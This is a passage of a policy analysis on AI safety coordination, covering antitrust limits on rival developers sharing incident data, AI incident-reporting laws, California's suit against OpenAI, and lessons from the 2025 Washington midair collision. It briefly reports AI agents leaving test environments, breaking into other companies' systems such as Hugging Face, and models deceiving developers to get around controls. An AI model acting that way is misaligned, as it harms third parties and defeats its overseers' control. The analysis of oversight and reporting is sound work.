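A firm that proposes to its rivals that they all delay training is offering to restrict output. Holland & Knight contrast a collective promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. Courts would treat the research agreement much more favorably. The firm that proposes a delay takes a legal risk even if no rival accepts, because the FTC has brought cases against firms for inviting competitors to collude.

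Firms can sometimes defend an ancillary restraint, which is a restriction that forms a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues that the rule of reason should apply to such restraints. For example, two developers that build a safety test together might agree not to publish it until they have removed its errors. An agreement to slow training generally would be much harder to defend this way, because delay would be its main purpose.

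### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that AI developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development, such as caps on the computing power used for training. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, possibly including "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

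Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption AI companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. A law that protected only the sharing of jailbreaks and incident reports would be far easier to justify than one that broad.

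The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Large developers could afford to comply with strict rules that might ruin a start-up, and an exemption would also let them settle matters among themselves. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of firms that ask for both. A developer could sincerely want binding rules for everyone and permission to coordinate until Congress passes them. But Ferguson's worry about start-ups holds whatever the firms' motives, and some smaller technology companies share it.

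Two officials from the previous administration also oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argues that existing law covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that firms don't need an exemption for legitimate work on safety and security "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". That offers some reassurance, but under Khan and Kanter the agencies withdrew the guidelines on which kinds of work were legitimate.

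Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the Antitrust Division, takes a similar view of the law but is more open to clarifying it. He cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a precedent and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

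Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One said that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can correct an outdated statute. Another pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which is a warning for bodies such as the planned SAFA. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

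Guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits. Judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and a customer or rival who wins a US antitrust case can collect three times the damage suffered. Private claims can be far larger than official penalties. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated its price. By mid-2026 the sellers' claims reportedly exceeded €10 billion, nearly 40 times the fine. Courts have not awarded those sums, and the case was about prices, but a company's lawyers would still consider the risk of such large claims.

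Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new case over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress. The alleged conduct is much closer to the proposal to delay training than to sharing information about a jailbreak.

The White House has meanwhile encouraged the firms to meet. In a voluntary accord of September 29, leading developers agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A voluntary accord can't suspend antitrust law, so the developers still need to be careful about what they discuss.

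### Whether law or fear holds firms back

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to exchanging release dates or agreeing to slow down, but a much smaller one to sharing jailbreaks and accounts of what went wrong, which a safety pool mainly needs. Enforcers from both parties say that legitimate safety work is lawful, and Miller, a practicing lawyer, thinks developers have more room for it than the debate about a waiver suggests. Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the FMF agreement and, in 2025, published the results of a joint exercise in which they tested each other's models.

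The six-week lapse of the 2015 Act was a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says that the lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. This is weak evidence, because the lapse was short, firms could expect Congress to renew the Act, and the 2014 statement did not depend on it. Still, if firms had been sharing only because of the exemption, many should have stopped in October 2025.

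Fear of antitrust law probably accounts for part of the year that the FMF agreement took to prepare, and it reportedly limits members' warnings about rivals who copy their models. Suppose a lawyer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that sharing a finding will lead to a lost case over $500 million in damages. Because antitrust damages are tripled, the expected loss is $1.5 million before legal fees, all of it borne by the firm that shares. Lawyers are also unlikely to be blamed for blocking a harmless exchange.

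A developer that would rather not admit to an embarrassing failure can also use antitrust law as an excuse. It can say that its lawyers advised against sharing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the true reason.

Developers could reduce the legal risk now. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, firms that notify the two agencies of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, which would cut the lawyer's estimate from $1.5 million to $500,000. Courts must also judge such ventures under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight call this only partial protection for a slowdown, but the law does cover exchanging and analyzing research information. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) likewise argues that policymakers already have the tools they need.

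The FMF could also describe its exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. Speed would matter, and there is a precedent for a fast answer. In 2020 the agencies promised to respond within seven days to requests about public health during the pandemic. The department normally publishes its letters, so outsiders would learn more about how the exchange works. If the department approved the sharing of near misses and break-ins, members that still withheld theirs could no longer easily blame antitrust law.

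## What regulators can obtain and act on that consortia cannot

A developer that reports a failure to a government agency avoids the antitrust risk of telling a rival. If the agency then warns other developers, the developers still haven't agreed on anything among themselves. Where the law requires the report, the developer can't use its lawyers' advice as a reason not to share.

Regulators and consortia also differ on the five questions that decide how much people can learn from a pool:

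| | Regulator pooling | Consortium pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Every firm the law covers, willing or not | Firms that choose to join |
| How much they share | What the law demands, if someone checks | What each member likes, including early and informal news |
| Are the data comparable? | Yes, if officials write one clear form | Yes, if members' engineers agree on a format |
| Who sees the results | Officials, and others only if officials pass them on | Members' technical staff, but rarely outsiders |
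| Who can act | Officials, who can order changes and sometimes stop a product | Each member, on its own products only |

Regulators' clearest advantage is that they can require reports from companies that haven't joined a consortium. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but the European Union can require a report from any of them that offers a sufficiently powerful model there. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but the law behind the code still applies to it. Reporting laws have gaps too, because most cover only large developers.

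A consortium is better placed than a regulator to get news early, but only if its members share it. An engineer can tell her counterpart at another firm about a strange test result the day she sees it, before anyone knows what caused it or whether it meets a legal definition. He can try to reproduce it on his own firm's model that evening. A mandatory report usually goes through lawyers, who have reason to say no more than the law requires, and the official who receives it may have neither the model nor the staff to check it.

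### What AI authorities can collect

Several laws require firms to report AI or cyber incidents, or soon will, and two government institutes test models that developers volunteer:

| Rule or program | What firms must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
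| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly those that kill or injure people | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments at critical infrastructure firms | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | No duty until a final rule takes effect |
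| US and British testing institutes | Nothing | None | Voluntary |

The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. No consortium described so far has these powers over its members.

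SB 53 has a much higher threshold. As passed in 2025, it counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. That helps explain why California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Most near misses would not meet these conditions.

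These laws don't yet give regulators the common reporting format that is supposed to be one of their advantages over consortia. From January, a developer whose model broke into another company might have five days to report it in the EU, 72 hours in New York if the incident met that state's definition, and no duty to report it in California, so officials could not simply add up the reports they received. A consortium with one incident form for all its members could collect more comparable reports.

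The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the compulsory reports that its voluntary exchange lacks. Congress wanted a final rule by October 2025, but CISA missed that date and moved its target to May 2026. Under the Act, regulators generally can't punish a firm on the basis of information they obtained only from its report, and nobody can use the report itself as evidence in a lawsuit. If a firm doesn't report, CISA can issue a subpoena.

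The testing institutes see models before the public does only if developers agree. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). A US executive order of June 2026 calls for voluntary government access to models and doesn't require developers to get approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*.

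### Why a reporting duty needs audits and penalties

A firm can hide an incident from a regulator as quietly as from a consortium, even when the law requires it to report. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a regulator that audits some firms and punishes those with unreported security breaches, because firms have little reason to report breaches voluntarily.

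Suppose reporting an incident would cost a firm $2 million in lawsuits and lost business. If a regulator audits one firm in ten each year, and an audit finds half of all unreported incidents, the firm has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million ($2 million ÷ 0.05) for reporting to be cheaper. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an expected cost of $50,000 at the same odds.

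Raising the penalty also hurts firms that never noticed a breach, because the auditors in the model can't distinguish them from firms that hid one. This is partly useful, since it gives firms a reason to watch their systems more closely, but a very high penalty punishes careful firms that were unlucky. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to find a penalty at which the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

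Auditors of AI developers would face the same problem. If an auditor finds in the logs that an agent left its test environment in May, and nobody reported it, the firm can say that its staff never read that part of the logs. To rule this out, the auditor would need internal messages or a witness. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a chance of finding a witness, but as passed it didn't require outside audits. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions two further bills on AI safeguards that Governor Gavin Newsom signed this fall.

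Private evaluators may do some of an auditor's work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. OpenAI said it would give them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This arrangement is closer to an INPO inspection than anything the FMF is known to do. The main differences are that OpenAI chose its own inspectors and that there is no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to respond to bad findings.

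### What California obtained from OpenAI

Because the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used his general powers. He announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

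On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

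IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Losing control could mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to one attacking another company. OpenAI says it has identified no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. It also says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, so it may have volunteered the figure.

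The state's complaint says the subpoena produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. If the state is right, a regulator with legal power to demand answers spent almost seven weeks and learned mainly how many incidents there were.

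Discovery in the lawsuit, in which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). A judge could also order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But Myrow notes that such disclosure depends on the case not settling before trial. If it settles, other developers could know that OpenAI had more than 80 incidents but learn almost nothing about how to prevent their own.

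The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's demand that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct could matter far more, as could an order to change how it tests models.

This is still more than outsiders have learned from the FMF about its members' own failures, but it came four months after the attack. An exchange in which engineers reported promptly could have warned the other firms long before anyone filed a complaint.

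### The Washington midair collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to the airport's Runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shore, flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane landing on that runway.

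The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, found that the FAA had plenty of evidence of the danger. Its chairwoman, Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave senators these measures of how often aircraft came close to one another near the airport:

| Source of the data | What it counted | Period | Average per month |
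|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports in ASIAS | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 1.5 |
| FAA radar data | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance systems in cockpits | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 |
| FAA radar data | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
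| FAA's automatic risk-detection system | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

The radar data contain 348 encounters within 500 feet. At 5.6 a month, they would span about 62 months, so the records may not cover the whole period. The airport had a close call every three weeks or 13 a day, depending on the definition. Although the FAA was the regulator, it had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, even for its own data, so its analysts could not easily compare airports or see whether the risk was rising.

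People had also spotted the problem without statistics. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet at almost the same place in 2013, the airport's tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but senior managers did not adopt it. The controllers then asked for warnings on the helicopter chart where collisions were most likely. The FAA refused because its charting rules allowed such "hotspots" only for ground movements. In July 2015, a confidential report described a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to runway 33, the same maneuver the jet that later crashed was making.

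The FAA's automatic system flagged individual flights for review, generating 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as near midair collisions. An encounter can be legal and still very dangerous, particularly where the rules let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight, as the helicopter crew had offered to do that night.

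The board's findings include ASIAS, though not as the main cause. ASIAS held 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. It also had access to the data behind the 390 monthly encounters and to records of collision-avoidance alerts from ground receivers, but it wasn't actively monitoring either. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS and reviewed the data it received from the program, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar-based measures. The Army wasn't a member, and it didn't collect flight data from its helicopters in a way that would have shown how often they flew above the permitted altitude.

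The voluntary pool also missed the hazard. Its members had information from the airplanes in these encounters, but the information from the helicopters belonged largely to operators who often didn't know they had been involved. One of those operators changed its procedures, without needing a fine or a rule, once it learned that its helicopters were setting off alerts in airliners.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash, and 44 days later, on March 14, 2025, it removed that section of Route 4 from the charts. Its controllers had first suggested doing so more than 11 years earlier. The FAA could have closed the route at any time, which no consortium had the power to do. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the agency for failing to analyze the available data properly or act on it in time.

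The case is somewhat unusual because the FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation. The failures lay mostly in the branch that operates the towers, and closing the route would have made that branch's job harder. An AI regulator would not normally develop the models it supervised, so it would have less to defend. It could still have the other problems the board found, such as data scattered across systems, reviewers who checked for broken rules instead of danger, and managers who ignored the staff closest to the work.

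The NTSB also had trouble getting information. Homendy writes that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide material investigators had requested, sometimes after agreeing to. California's difficulties with a private company are less surprising if one federal agency can't easily get complete answers from another when investigating 67 deaths.

In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify the operators involved. Homendy told senators that month that the FAA had begun evaluating its data but had not yet produced a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026). The Department of Transportation said the FAA had acted immediately on the board's urgent recommendations and would consider the rest.

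### Do reporting duties discourage sharing?

The FMF argues that a duty to report can make firms say less to one another. A developer that discusses an odd result with rivals creates a record that it knew about the problem. If the legal deadline for reporting starts at that moment, its lawyers may tell the engineers not to discuss anything until they have finished investigating. For the same reason, airlines insisted that FAA inspectors could not search their voluntary reports, and E-ISAC is kept separate from the people who enforce electricity standards.

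Controllers at the Reagan National tower had to report certain events and could report other concerns through a protected voluntary program. They filed 520 voluntary reports between January 2011 and August 2023, or about 40 a year, so the mandatory system evidently did not stop them from reporting voluntarily. The mandatory reports were less complete than the rules required. A retired air traffic specialist told investigators that events had gone unreported on multiple occasions and that she had faced harassment for objecting to unsafe practices.

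The Army unit had nearly the opposite problem. Investigators found that its pilots generally felt free to raise safety concerns, yet its safety manager knew of no near-midair-collision report from any of them. Homendy cites research in which pilots attributed under-reporting to the effort of writing a report, doubt that it would change anything, and fear of the consequences. Even without that fear, pilots may therefore submit very few reports if they don't expect them to change anything.

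A legal duty to report serious incidents can make developers share less voluntarily, and how much harm this does depends on what the duty obtains. Suppose that developers have 100 findings a year, 10 serious incidents and 90 near misses, and voluntarily share 30% of each. A new law then obtains nine of the ten serious incidents but makes developers more cautious about sharing near misses. If every finding is equally useful, the law reduces what people learn once near-miss sharing falls below about 23%. If a serious incident is more than 4.5 times as useful as a near miss, people learn more under the law even if near-miss sharing stops completely.

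This calculation assumes that officials pass on what they receive. If they don't share the nine reports, other developers lose the information about near misses and get nothing in exchange. A duty to inform only the regulator, like the one GovAI criticizes in the EU, is therefore much easier to attack.

Others argue that voluntary sharing won't last without a mandate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2024 that nothing verified whether companies were following their own safety plans: "They just said they will." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. According to Greek and American press accounts, state bodies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, evaluators inside the companies would have employee-like access, and the government could block a model that failed.

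InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic welcomes voluntary commitments such as the White House accord but argues that a single company backing out would be enough to endanger the public. He wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Anthropic may simply want to experiment first, but a company also has an obvious reason to accept a long delay only when its rivals must accept it too.

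Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, and the FTC chairman has accused large developers of seeking rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. AI safety experts and progressive lawmakers quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) instead say the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in regulation once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

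His case for compulsory testing is stronger than any case for compelling informal conversation. A law can require a firm to let testers in, run a standard test or report an escape by a deadline, but it can't make an engineer mention a half-formed suspicion. The proposal would also leave developers open to ordinary lawsuits even when they followed the new rules, so they would still have reason to word reports cautiously.

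### Ways to combine the two

Aviation already has separate channels for mandatory reports and confidential ones. NASA runs one of the confidential channels, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so that pilots can admit mistakes without reporting them directly to the FAA. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within 10 days.

An AI version could require developers to tell an authority about every actual intrusion into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would report near misses to a separate body with no power to punish them. The rules would have to prevent a firm from protecting itself by describing a real break-in as a near miss. CIRCIA is a possible model because it limits what regulators can do with a report but still lets them punish a firm using evidence they obtained elsewhere.

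A data steward could also report trends to the regulator without naming firms. For example, a steward that noticed the string of break-ins during Irregular's tests could have pointed officials to the contractor without identifying any developer. With only six members, though, some patterns would be easy to trace to particular firms, so the steward might have to describe the hazard without saying how many firms had reported it.

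The Washington collision is a reason to add a deadline for regulators to respond to warnings. A regulator might have 90 days, for example, to say publicly what it had done about a warning or why it had done nothing. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 recalled getting little explanation of why their superiors had not adopted the idea. A required answer might not have changed the decision, but it would have given an auditor or a senator a document to question.

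Anthropic's draft federal bill would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, review each large developer and report certain imminent risks to the government within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. Evaluators might therefore send the department many warnings that it could not act on, and the bill would also override some state laws and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model.

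Singapore's proposal includes reports from governments and businesses that use frontier models, a source that the FMF and most reporting laws neglect. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on October 28 that information about the models' safety comes mainly from their developers, although these users also see serious failures and near misses. Many of these events would not trigger any existing duty to report, according to The Straits Times. For instance, a bank that found its AI agent approving payments it should have blocked could report this through the pilot even if the agent's developer had never noticed.

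Wong presented the idea to an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The pilot would rely on goodwill, so it would have the usual weaknesses of voluntary sharing. But any later mandate could use the incident categories its participants agreed on and its secure method for exchanging reports across borders.
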